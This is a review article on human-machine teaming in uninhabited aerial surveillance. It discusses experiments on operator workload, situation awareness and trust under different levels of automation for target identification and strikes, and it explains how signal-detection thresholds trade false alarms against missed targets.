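# Human-machine teaming in uninhabited aerial surveillance: how AI alerts and proactive behaviour affect operator performance and trust

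## The operator's task and how performance and trust are measured

Human-machine teaming is work that people and machines do together towards a shared goal. In aerial surveillance, the machines are drones (aircraft with no pilot aboard, also called uninhabited, unmanned or uncrewed aerial vehicles, UAVs or UAS) and the software that steers them and sorts their camera footage. The human team member, the operator, supervises one or more drones, their sensors or the software that runs them. Since at least the early 2000s, researchers have run experiments on when this software should draw the operator's attention to something, offer advice or act on its own. The word "team" somewhat overstates the relationship. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) remarked that people still treated drones as sophisticated equipment, and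 trusted a colleague they believed was human more than a machine of the same ability.

### A mission from the operator's seat

Much of surveillance is comparing the ground with earlier images. A project manager at the Ukrainian drone maker TAF Industries described the work to RBC-Ukraine in autumn 2026. An experienced crew flies over the same sector for months, and its main job on each flight is to notice what has changed since the previous mission, such as fresh vehicle tracks or a newly dug trench. Staff at a command post watch the same video. If a tired operator misses something, analysts there replay the video and check it against other intelligence. By day the camera shows a lot of detail, but a net or a fold in the ground will hide a vehicle. At night the thermal camera shows far less, but a running engine stands out sharply against cold earth.

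Fire services use drones in a similar way. Bakowski (2025) describes larger drones that map the edge of a wildfire with thermal cameras and smaller ones that send live video and find hot spots. Operators also have to track the airspace around the drone, which is harder in poor visibility.

Besides watching video, the operator checks that each drone is on its route, has enough battery and has a position fix. The operator also decides whether a shape on the screen is a target and reports it to whoever needs to know. A trained person can do all this for one drone. Armed forces would like the same person to supervise several, because operators are scarcer than aircraft. Chen and colleagues noted that this adds to an already heavy workload. One person can supervise several drones only if software does most of the flying.

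Researchers estimate "fan-out", the number of drones one person can handle, from how long a drone works usefully on its own and how long each intervention takes. If a drone runs for five minutes after half a minute of attention, one person can keep roughly ten going. Fan-out changes with the task and the software, so no single number holds for all drones.

### What happens as the fleet grows

In *FleetScape* (2026), Xu, Garcia and colleagues put six experienced pilots in charge of 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting city buildings. The drones flew themselves. Each pilot wore a headset displaying a miniature three-dimensional model of the site, and stepped in when a drone lost its GPS position or when a different route would cover more ground. Three times in each seven-minute session, the experimenter froze the simulation and hid the display. The experimenter then asked about the mission,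 such as which buildings had drones working on them, and about the drones (how many had stopped, why, and how many were likely to stop in the next minute).

| Average for six pilots | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' status (1 = all correct) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (1 = all correct) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness as the pilots rated it themselves | 7.7 | 6.1 | 4.8 |
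| Workload (ten-point scale) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

When the number of drones rose from 5 to 10, pilots lost track of which ones were in trouble, though they still had a fair understanding of how the mission was going. They rerouted aircraft to finish buildings sooner when they had 5 drones, but with 15, most of them left the software alone and waited for something to go wrong. One pilot called 5 drones comfortable and 10 "pushing it", and would fly 15 only in a simulator.

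The fall in output per drone is harder to interpret because the whole site had only 532 points. If each point counts once, fifteen drones could not have averaged more than 35.5, however well the pilot supervised them, so the limited number of points must explain some of the fall. Multiplying the average per drone by fleet size gives totals of about 198, 382 and 482 points, so the largest fleet still covered the most. Xu and colleagues calculated a fan-out of 10.6 for their system, treated it as an upper bound, and took 5 to 10 drones as the practical range. With only six pilots, this is a rough guide. The study also tested only one display, so its results show the effect of fleet size but not how much the three-dimensional model helped.

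*Understanding Situation Awareness in Multi-UAV Supervision* (Jia, Shridhar Alva and colleagues, 2026) examined the effect of the display in a simulated wildfire. Participants had to interpret what several video feeds showed, whereas most earlier studies had asked people to track the aircraft. Accuracy fell when more targets were in view and when events came close together. It rose when the display gathered the information in one place and when people could look back at what they had missed. Jia and colleagues put the same kinds of question to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which did better than the human operators on overall patterns but worse on particular objects that needed context. Models have improved so much since then that humans may well no longer have the advantage on those objects.

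Part of the operator's difficulty is that hazards in the air can approach from different heights. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, had 18 people monitor a simulated car and a simulated drone for approaching vehicles. Hazards could start from eight positions on one plane around the car and from fourteen positions at three heights around the drone. Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher when monitoring the drone. A vest that vibrated on the side of the approaching hazard raised their rated awareness. The team found no matching rise in workload, although 18 people are too few to rule out a modest one.

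Fleets also change size mid-mission as drones fail or return to charge. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. After a small decrease in drones, people tended to report more workload than the new number alone would explain, as if some strain carried over. After a small increase, they tended to report less. Jumps of eight or more drones removed this effect, and people were less accurate after large increases. The paper reports averages with error bars but no significance tests, and the volunteers were not drone operators, so the findings are tentative and need follow-up.

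### Software that flags objects

The Drive's *Reaper Drone Flies With Podded AI* describes an early case of software picking objects out of drone video. In 2020, General Atomics flew its Reaper drone with a computer called Agile Condor in a pod. Because the sensors collect more than analysts can review, the computer detects and classifies objects on board and sends those to people on the ground. It discards imagery in which it finds nothing of interest, which saves bandwidth but also means nobody on the ground can catch what the software missed.

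By 2026 such tools had reached front-line crews. The TAF Industries manager told RBC-Ukraine that algorithms highlight anything whose outline resembles a vehicle or a camouflaged position, act as a safety net and lower the operator's workload. The workload claim is the manufacturer's own and comes without any measurement. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that a US Army research centre has tried its target-recognition software with an operational unit and adjusted it after soldiers' comments, with a live flight test still to come. Neither account gives the rate of misses or false alarms, which operators need to judge how far to rely on the highlighted boxes.

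### How much the machine does, and what it does unasked

Besides highlighting an object, the software could propose a response to it or carry one out. The level of automation is how much of a task, from detecting to deciding to acting, the machine does, and whether a person must approve it. The usual ten-step scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which dealt with remotely operated underwater vehicles. The later version that Chen and colleagues reproduce runs roughly as follows.

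| Level | What the machine does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the operator decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Acts unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the operator as necessary |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request |
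| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the operator |

Two of these arrangements, management by consent and management by exception, come up often. In management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves (level 5, though some authors extend the term down to level 3). In management by exception, the machine acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time (level 6). In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, airline pilots mostly preferred consent in normal conditions, and exception when they were short of time or the task mattered little. Experiments with drones have tested whether these preferences match performance.

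A single automation level for a whole system doesn't show which parts of the task are automated more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting), each of which can have its own level. Agile Condor does most of the acquiring and much of the analysis but leaves the decision to people, whereas an autopilot may decide and act with hardly any analysis of the scene.

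The scale has another awkward feature for anyone interested in alerts. Levels 7, 8 and 9 involve the same amount of action and differ only in what the operator hears about it, so the scale runs together how much the machine does and how much it tells. It helps to pull these apart. Proactive behaviour is informing, advising or acting without being asked, and each form leaves the operator with different work:

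- **Telling.** The machine raises an alert, a signal that something needs the operator's attention. The operator still has to find out what has happened and decide what to do.
- **Recommending.** The machine proposes a new route, say, or a label for an object. The operator has to judge the proposal, which can take as long as working out the answer.
- **Acting.** The drone turns away from a threat by itself. The operator saves the effort of deciding, but may then have to work out why the aircraft is not where it should be.

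Transparency can be combined with any of them. It means showing the operator what the machine intends to do, why, and what it expects to happen. This information uses screen space and takes time to read.

### Measuring workload and awareness

Performance is easy to measure. Experimenters count the targets that operators find, the targets they miss and their wrong identifications, and time how long they take to respond. Operators' mental states have to be measured less directly.

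Workload is the mental effort a task demands. The standard instrument is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire from 1988 with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well people think they did. In the full version the respondent also goes through all fifteen pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that mattered more to the task. The number of times a scale wins is its weight *w*, and with *r* as the rating,

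overall workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15.

Operators fill in the workload questionnaire after the task, so their overall rating can hide a very demanding half-minute. Hunt and colleagues point out that this makes it unsuitable for software that is meant to adapt while the operator works, which is why researchers have also tried measuring brain activity, heart rate and pupil size. An older method is to add a second task, such as answering radio calls, and measure how much performance on it drops when the main task gets hard.

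Situation awareness is perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. The FleetScape study used the best-known test of it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which experimenters freeze the simulation, blank the screens, ask questions and mark the answers against what was really happening. SAGAT's main strength is that it measures knowledge, but it interrupts the task and rewards a good memory. A second method, SPAM, asks the questions while the display stays in view. In the wildfire study, people did better on questions about single objects, which followed SPAM, than on questions about the whole scene, which followed SAGAT, so part of that gap may be due to memory. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* describes a test that needs no spoken answer, in which the experimenters ask a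 pilot where a drone is and time how long the pilot's gaze takes to reach it.

The cheap alternative is to ask people how aware they felt. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does this, and computes

awareness = understanding + supply of attention − demand on attention.

Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which SAGAT scores tracked what people knew, while SART ratings were more closely related to their confidence. In their own data, the "demand" part of SART rose with NASA-TLX workload in all six conditions, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90. A low SART score therefore partly reflects workload, and the result with the vibrating vest concerns how aware people felt. The FleetScape figures may show the same difference between felt and actual awareness. When the number of drones rose from 10 to 15, the pilots' own ratings dropped by a fifth, but their answers about the drones'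 status were hardly worse.

### Trust, and what operators actually do

Trust is the operator's attitude that the machine will help achieve a goal under uncertainty, a definition Chen and colleagues take from Lee and See (2004). Researchers measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving a task to the machine or acting on its output, however much the operator reports trusting it. Researchers measure it by counting how often people accept a recommendation, override it or switch the automation off.

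Compliance is responding when the machine raises an alert, and it shows in how often and how fast people react. Reliance on silence is assuming that all is well while the machine raises no alert, and it shows in how seldom people look at the raw video during that time. False alarms and misses harm compliance and reliance differently. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output without enough checking, or missing what it fails to report. In a 2008 fault-finding experiment by Manzey and colleagues, about half the participants followed the machine when its diagnosis was wrong.

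In principle the rule for reliance is simple. The operator should step in only when

P(operator is right) > P(machine is right).

In practice people know neither probability well, and their use of a machine depends on more than what they think of it. Lee and Moray found in the 1990s that people switched to manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation, so an operator can think highly of a machine and still not use it. Some people also want to keep control of the decision. In a 2007 experiment by Beck and colleagues, 84% of participants tended to underuse a target-detection aid even though they knew it was better than they were. People who have several tasks at once, by contrast, rely on automation that they would check if they had only one.

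How much people rely on a machine also depends on when they see its answer. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who made up their minds before seeing the machine's answer mostly stuck to their own, while people who saw the answer together with the scene relied on it too much, even though the machine was the same. This is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only a trust questionnaire. A drone experiment that finds higher trust has not shown that operators use the machine better.

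### What automation leaves for people

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied people running industrial plants, gave the classic account of why all this is hard. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate whatever they can, leaving the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

People are bad at the first job, monitoring. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even a motivated person can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor it, but somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, so she suggested "alarms on alarms". The second job, taking over, requires skill, which fades without use, and a feel for the current state of the process. Plant operators used to build up that feel by arriving a quarter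 to half an hour before their shift. A person who takes over in a hurry lacks both the skill and the feel, and needs more skill than average because the machine tends to fail when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Later evidence from cockpits supports her point about monitoring. In one study that Chen and colleagues review, pilots noticed only 1 of 32 unexpected changes in what their automation was doing. Her point applies less well to drones. A surveillance operator with ten video feeds more often has too much to look at than too little, and the FleetScape pilots lost track of their drones within minutes, long before boredom could set in. But seven-minute sessions can't show what happens in the third hour of a quiet patrol, when the half-hour limit should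 apply.

Both conditions seem to call for more alerts, but alerts can also make operators perform worse. Cummings found in 2004 that instant messages distracted people from supervising simulated missiles and left them less aware of the situation when they returned to the task. In other experiments, switching between tasks slowed responses by several seconds. Bainbridge reported a case from 1980 in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well. Chen and colleagues concluded that software should interrupt only in an emergency or when the operator isn't busy. That is sound advice if the software can detect those situations, but often it can't. Suppose a detector picks up what may be a vehicle under a net while the operator is steering another drone out of trouble. An alert would draw attention away from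 that drone, possibly for a rock. If the detector doesn't send an alert and the shape was a vehicle, the operator may never find out.

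## Four levels of authority over target identification

After a detector finds a shape, a person or machine still has to identify it. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022) varied how much of that decision the machine made, while keeping its accuracy constant. They tested 49 people and analysed the results of 41, whose average age was 24. Just over half had never flown a drone, and only 17% had more than five hours' experience.

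### Finding a safe route for a convoy

Each participant worked with four simulated drones that searched a desert landscape for soldiers, to find a route where a friendly convoy would meet no enemies. The drones flew themselves and took a photograph whenever they detected someone. One screen showed their live video, and the other showed a map and a list of the photographs, with an "urgent" tab for those awaiting a decision and a "solved" tab for the rest. Every photograph needed a label (friendly, neutral or enemy), and after five minutes the participant chose a route.

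Everyone flew four missions, one at each level of automation, in an order that varied from person to person:

- **Manual.** The machine took the photograph. The participant chose a label from a menu and confirmed it.
- **Advice.** A message gave the machine's opinion, for instance that a drone "thinks" the soldier is friendly. The participant still had to choose a label and confirm it.
- **Consent.** The machine had already selected a label in the menu. The participant either confirmed it or changed it first.
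- **Veto.** The machine chose the label, confirmed it and filed the photograph under "solved". The participant could open the entry and change the label, but didn't have to.

This veto differs slightly from management by exception as defined earlier, because it had no countdown. The label took effect at once, so Rebensky and colleagues place it at level 7 of the ten-step scale.

In each mission the drones flew past 26 targets and failed to photograph two. At the three levels where the machine also labelled targets, it mislabelled two of the other 24. It was therefore about 92% accurate at both finding and labelling targets, and the experimenters told participants to expect about 90%. Participants who suspected that a drone had missed something could watch the video and take a photograph manually.

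| Average for 41 people | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress (distress questionnaire) | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| How effective people rated the level (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| People who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were both significantly better than manual and advice on accuracy, workload and stress. Consent and veto did not differ significantly from each other, and neither did manual and advice.

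The gain in accuracy was real but small, a little more than one target in 26. The machine alone would have missed two targets and mislabelled two, getting 22 out of 26 right (84.6%), almost exactly what people scored when they did all the labelling themselves. If the percentages in the table cover all 26 targets, people and machine together got about 23 right under both consent and veto. That is roughly one more than the machine alone, with about three still wrong or unfound.

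### Why consent helped and advice didn't

With manual labelling, participants had to open each photograph, decide what it showed, pick a label and confirm it. They had five minutes for twenty-four photographs, or 12.5 seconds each. Advice from the machine removed none of these steps and added a message to read. One participant said it "still feels like manual", and many reported second-guessing themselves when the machine's suggestion was wrong. Participants rated advice as significantly less effective than manual labelling.

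Consent saved a step when the machine's label was right, about eleven times in twelve, because the participant then only had to look and confirm. Veto removed the last compulsory step, which explains why it had the lowest workload. But stress was slightly, though not significantly, higher than with consent, and some participants disliked having the drone decide before they had seen the picture.

The wording may also have affected the results. In the advice condition, the machine "thinks" a soldier is an enemy, while in the consent condition it has "marked" the soldier as one. Rebensky and colleagues suspect that "thinks" made people wonder why the machine had reached that conclusion. Since the wording and the number of steps changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects. A designer who wants to improve the advice condition could start by testing each change separately.

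With consent, participants saw every label before it was settled, which exposed mistakes. Veto saved them that step, so a wrong label went straight into a list of finished work among some twenty correct ones, and nothing prompted them to open it. The share of wrong labels that participants left uncorrected rose with the level of automation and was highest with veto.

People also found the fewest missed targets with veto, even fewer than with manual labelling. This is harder to explain, because veto left them the most time to watch the video, and most said it helped them do so. Rebensky and colleagues attribute it to complacency. They didn't report significance tests for either kind of mistake, and there were just two of each per mission, so the pattern is only suggestive.

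People caught more of the machine's mistakes with consent than with veto, but their overall accuracy was hardly any better. They must have lost targets somewhere else, perhaps by changing correct labels or by running out of time to confirm them. Veto avoids the second problem because a photograph that nobody opens still has a label, which is usually right.

Rebensky and colleagues take the low numbers of wrong routes with advice and consent as a sign that these levels keep people involved, but consent and veto differ by only one person, so the choice of route can't settle the matter. They recommend letting the machine detect objects but requiring a person's consent before it identifies them. That seems sensible where a wrong label could get someone killed, but the recommendation rests mostly on the mistakes people caught. The overall scores give no reason to prefer consent.

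### What the trust results can't show

Participants rated their trust in the machine after each mission, and the ratings did not differ significantly between the four levels (*p* = 0.26). Differences at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time even if the level had no effect on trust. To show that trust was equal across the levels, researchers would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore and show that their data rule out anything larger. Rebensky and colleagues reported no such test.

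They also excluded six people whose trust ratings and number of hand-taken photographs were far from the average. Dropping outliers can remove noise, but it may also have removed the people whose trust reacted most strongly to the change of level. Checking this would require analysing the data both with and without them.

The photographs were meant to measure distrust through behaviour, on the theory that people who trust the drones don't do the drones' job. People took the most photographs at the advice level and the next most at the consent level. This difference was significant on its own (*p* = 0.039), but the combined test of ratings and photographs just missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.06), so the evidence is weak.

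The number of photographs a participant took by hand is also ambiguous evidence of distrust. Only a photograph taken by hand could record a target that the drones had missed, and the experimenters had told everyone that the drones would miss some. A participant who took many may have distrusted the drones or simply understood that they would miss targets. One who took few may have trusted the drones, been too busy (likely with manual labelling) or stopped paying attention (possible with veto). The analysis treated these photographs as good performance in one part and as distrust in another.

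Trust may well have stayed about the same, because the machine was equally accurate throughout and five minutes is a short time to form a new opinion of it. But people can check a machine's work less without trusting it more, and a questionnaire would not measure that.

### Strikes that go ahead unless someone stops them

In a surveillance mission there is time to correct a wrong label before the convoy sets off. A weapon allows no such correction. At MIT, in work for Boeing, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, put one person in charge of four simulated drones with 19 targets to destroy in half an hour. At each target the drone had to arm and fire within a window of about 30 seconds. The orders kept changing, as new targets appeared, old ones came off the list and drones had to return to base early.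 Each person completed one session with 7 such changes and another with 13. (How often the software itself should prompt for a new plan is a separate question.)

The researchers compared four kinds of decision support. The manual version showed the schedule as a table, and the "passive" version showed the same information as coloured timelines. The "active" version also highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once, and recommended asking for a later deadline for one of the targets. The "super active" version was management by exception in the strict sense, because the software armed and fired by itself unless the operator cancelled. A countdown box gave the operator up to 30 seconds to cancel.

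Management by exception had the best overall score, which combined targets destroyed, damage checks and penalties. Drones also spent the least time waiting under it. But only twelve operators took part, three at each level, with each operator using one level. The effect of level on the score was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). In the busier session, management by exception was significantly better than the active version, but not significantly better than the table or the plain timelines.

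The active version did worst, which the researchers had not expected. Its highlighting drew attention to problems many minutes ahead. Operators tried to perfect the whole timetable by requesting one delay after another, and neglected drones that needed immediate attention. Each delay also tended to disrupt arrival times at later targets. In the busy session, operators fell behind and could not recover. The advice was often correct about a given conflict, but following it sometimes removed that conflict and created another.

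It is unclear whether exception led to more strikes on targets that operators should have spared, although the report's summary says it did. The twelve operators made eight such strikes, seven of them in the busy session, where each operator had about three chances to make one. The strikes were more common with exception than with the two timeline versions, but most common with manual control, and the differences between levels were far from significant (*p* = 0.88). The causes may have differed between manual control and exception. Manual operators had settled into a fast routine of scanning and firing, in which they could miss that a target had been cancelled. Operators with exception seem to have left firing to the software and watched it too little.

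Counting these errors understates their importance, and a performance score that adds them to late arrivals can hide it. Mitchell and colleagues mention the US Army's Patriot missile system, which crews often run in a mode where it fires unless they intervene. During the war in Iraq, it shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

Mitchell and colleagues also found that operators at the exception level understood the current situation best, although they were no better at predicting what would come next. It would be odd for complacent operators to have excellent awareness, but the way the team measured awareness may explain the result. They had asked operators questions during the mission, but dropped the answers because the answers did not match ratings based on observed behaviour. Those ratings included how long drones loitered needlessly at targets. Software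 that fires automatically will reduce loitering whatever the operator knows, so the software probably accounts for part of the advantage.

However, operators with exception took about as long to answer their commander's questions as those with manual control, and longer than those with the timelines alone. The researchers had expected exception to leave operators with the most spare attention. They suggest that staying informed took extra effort once operators no longer carried out the strikes themselves.

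The most useful finding is that drones waited mainly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed anything. This accounted for 63% of the waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. Drones also waited while the operator worked out a command for them or was busy with another drone. More automation shortens these other waits fairly reliably, but it does less to shorten those caused by failure to notice. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that this limits how many drones one person can supervise, however capable the drones are.

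### Consent against exception

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had earlier found a different ranking when they compared manual control, consent and exception in a simulated search for targets, with decision aids of differing accuracy. Operators performed clearly better with consent than with either of the others. The usual explanation for such a result, which Rebensky and colleagues give, is that manual control overloads people, while a system they need only overrule lets them slack off until it is too late.

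Mitchell and colleagues' active version has little in common with consent, although they regarded it as the closest match and therefore saw a conflict. It left all the arming and firing to the operator and added the job of bargaining over deadlines. That makes it a form of advice, and it did no better than advice did in the convoy experiment. The MIT study didn't test consent, so it can't show that exception is better than consent.

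Exception has an advantage that becomes clear only with larger fleets, because it doesn't require the operator to spend time approving every action, as consent does. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, experienced operators could monitor the health of up to 15 drones each, but could manage the missions and sensors of no more than three. The same article compares this with earlier work, including Ruff's, in which one person could control four or five vehicles under consent. Only exception allowed one person to control many more. An air force that wants one operator for a dozen drones will therefore find it hard to require approval for every action.

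*The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation* (Lin, 2017) is the most direct comparison of consent and exception in surveillance. Each of the 101 participants, all psychology students, managed four simulated drones for an hour at only one level of authority. In one task they counted the diamonds among about twenty symbols laid over an aerial image. In another they looked at blurred pictures of tanks and decided whether to authorise a weapon, using small differences in the hull and gun barrel to tell hostile tanks from allied ones. The machine recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time. If a student didn't answer within 20 or 30 seconds, the item counted as missed under consent, while under exception the machine's answer went through.

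| | Consent | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the machine | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Items the student never opened | 5.1 | 7.1 |

The exception level made people rely on the machine a little more and look a little less, and both differences were significant. Workload did not differ between the two levels, and Lin lists no significant effect of the level on accuracy.

Lin's counting method may explain part of the gap in reliance. Under consent, an item that ran out of time lowered the percentage. Under exception, no item was counted that way because the machine had answered, so a student who ignored an item could look the same as one who agreed. The neglected items are better evidence, but even they don't prove carelessness, since a busy person may be using their time well by skipping an item the machine will probably get right and attending to something else.

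Half the students had many more side tasks, such as answering radio calls and checking warning lights, which raised the total from 6 tasks a minute to 14. The extra tasks mattered more than the level of automation. Average workload rose from 46 to 57, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.1%, and the number of items students never opened more than doubled, from 3.9 to 8.4. In the tank task, the busier students followed the automation less often, 70% of the time compared with 75%, though items that timed out under consent may again explain some of the difference.

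In the tank task, students averaged 75.7% correct, less than the 80% they would have scored by accepting every recommendation. They did better at counting diamonds, with 82.3%. Asking for consent protects against the machine's errors only if the person can recognise them. The students had an hour of training and were looking at deliberately degraded pictures, and a trained analyst should do better. Still, experimenters ought to report how people compare with the machine alone, and they rarely do.

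### Moving between levels

In practice, operators work at different levels for different tasks, and they take control and give it back. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarised several years of experiments at the US Air Force Research Laboratory with the simulator that Lin later used. In several of them, participants first divided new imaging jobs among the drones and then approved new routes. They finished both tasks faster when both had a similar level of automation than when one level was high and the other low. When the experimenters made the mission harder, they saw signs of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. Choosing the ideal level for each task separately could therefore make the whole job harder.

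The same experiments show that giving the automation more authority doesn't always save time. In one, people took longer over routes when the automation did more, because they stopped to verify its imperfect suggestions. In another, they checked too little and missed a routing error after a run of correct routes. A designer can't assume which reaction a given operator will have.

Operators can set the level themselves. Compared with having software raise and lower it according to their performance, this made them slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere but slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that delegating keeps people alert but adds some work. Highly extraverted participants tended to choose exception, while less extraverted ones preferred consent.

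All these experiments used simulated drones. For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues at the University of Southampton interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones about real flights. Five pilots were from the Royal Air Force and four from companies. Each described one occasion when they had stepped in during automated flight, and another when the system had intervened or called for them to do so. The pilots had intervened to avoid bad weather or other aircraft, correct a mistaken input, or deal with a developing fault. Nearly all the system's interventions followed a failure on board, most often of the sensors that measure airspeed and altitude.

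The pilots' trust depended heavily on whether they understood what the aircraft was doing. One recalled a moment of not trusting it "because I don't know what it's doing". Another said that an automatic speed or height hold can do the opposite of what the pilot has just asked for, which makes the pilot want to take over until the reason becomes clear. Seeing the system cope with a failure raised trust, as did displays showing that most things were normal. Several pilots said they had to keep relying on the automation regardless, because they couldn't fly the aircraft by hand, so their reliance is a very weak indicator of their trust.

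Nine interviews can't establish how common these problems are, and the researchers asked only for incidents that had ended safely, which excludes the handovers that went worst. But the interviews do show a difficulty that the level-of-automation experiments leave out. A pilot who takes control must first work out what has failed, using readings that may be wrong or out of date, without the engine noise and vibration that would help in a cockpit. In the convoy study, a participant who wanted to overrule the machine had the photograph in front of them.

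Grindley and colleagues turned the pilots' complaints into design requirements. Displays should show safe limits beside each reading, so pilots don't have to remember them, and should mark stale data. Sound or touch could replace some of the cues a pilot on board would have. Training should include partial failures, so pilots learn how the automation behaves as conditions gradually worsen.

Their most telling requirement concerns faults that have not yet triggered a warning. Three of the nine pilots had intervened in a failure before the system reported it. A warning usually comes only when a reading crosses a fixed threshold, so a slow decline can continue for some time without one. A display that shows the trend as well as the current value gives the pilot a chance to notice the problem before the warning.

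## Alerts that raise false alarms or miss targets

Lowering the threshold for fault warnings would give operators earlier warnings but also more false alarms. Designers of target detectors face the same trade-off. If the software alerts the operator to every faint shape, most alerts will be false, but limiting alerts to obvious shapes will cause it to miss targets such as a vehicle under a net.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

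Signal detection theory describes this choice with two quantities, sensitivity and threshold. The theory treats the software as giving each scene a score for how likely it is to contain a target. Scenes with targets tend to score higher than empty ones, but the scores overlap because some rocks and trucks look alike. Sensitivity is how far apart the two sets of scores are. The threshold is the score above which the software raises an alert.

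A better camera or algorithm increases sensitivity, but moving the threshold doesn't. A lower threshold catches more targets (hits) and also produces more alerts about empty scenes (false alarms), while a higher one reduces both. The usual measure of sensitivity, *d′* ("d-prime"), depends on the hit rate, which is the share of target scenes that trigger an alert, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of empty scenes that do:

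*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A detector that alerts at random has a *d′* of 0. One with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate has a *d′* of 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9.

Even at those rates, most alerts can be false, because most surveillance scenes are empty. Suppose a drone films 1,000 scenes and 20 of them (2%) contain a target. The detector finds 18 targets and misses 2. It also raises false alerts for 5% of the 980 empty scenes, or 49 scenes. Only 18 of its 67 alerts (27%) are correct. The next table shows how these results change if the designer moves the detector's threshold, assuming that its scores follow bell curves.

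| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Missed targets | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 73% | 1% | 14.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 60% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| Lenient | 95% | 10% | 19 | 98 | 1 | 16% |

Overall accuracy does not show how often a detector raises false alarms or misses targets. With the middle threshold, the detector is right in 949 of the 1,000 scenes, or 95%. A detector that never raised an alert would be right in 98%, because so few scenes contain targets. An operator therefore learns very little from a manufacturer's claim of 95% accuracy without knowing how rare the targets are.

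Collision warnings in aviation have the same problem. In *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, McCarley and Wickens expected software that warns drone operators about other aircraft to produce many false alarms, because conflicts are rare and missing one can have severe consequences. In some air traffic control systems, more than half of conflict alerts may be false.

### When an alert is worth the interruption

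A simple rule tells the designer where to put the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that a scene contains a target, *L* the loss from missing it, and *C* the cost of interrupting the operator. Without an alert, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With an alert, the operator pays *C* whatever the scene contains. The software should therefore raise an alert when

*p* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / *L*.

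If missing a target is as bad as 20 interruptions, an alert is justified when it has at least a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of being correct. This threshold allows many false alarms, because alerts that are wrong 19 times out of 20 still meet it.

For the detector in the table, moving from the strict threshold to the middle one adds about 43 alerts, of which 3.5 (8%) are right. Moving on to the lenient threshold adds another 50, of which one (2%) is right. If we count each missed target as 20 interruptions, only the first change is worthwhile. Alerts and missed targets together then amount to about 134 interruptions with the strict threshold, 107 with the middle one and 137 with the lenient one.

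The rule assumes that the operator would miss the target without an alert and will act on every alert. The first assumption is easy to relax, because a missing alert does less harm if the operator would find some targets unaided. The second is about how people behave, so experiments can test it.

### Flying, searching and watching the gauges

At the University of Illinois, Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and colleagues had people fly a simulated drone with the help of alerts scripted to be wrong some of the time. The results therefore concern how people react to a given error rate and do not show how good detectors were then or are now.

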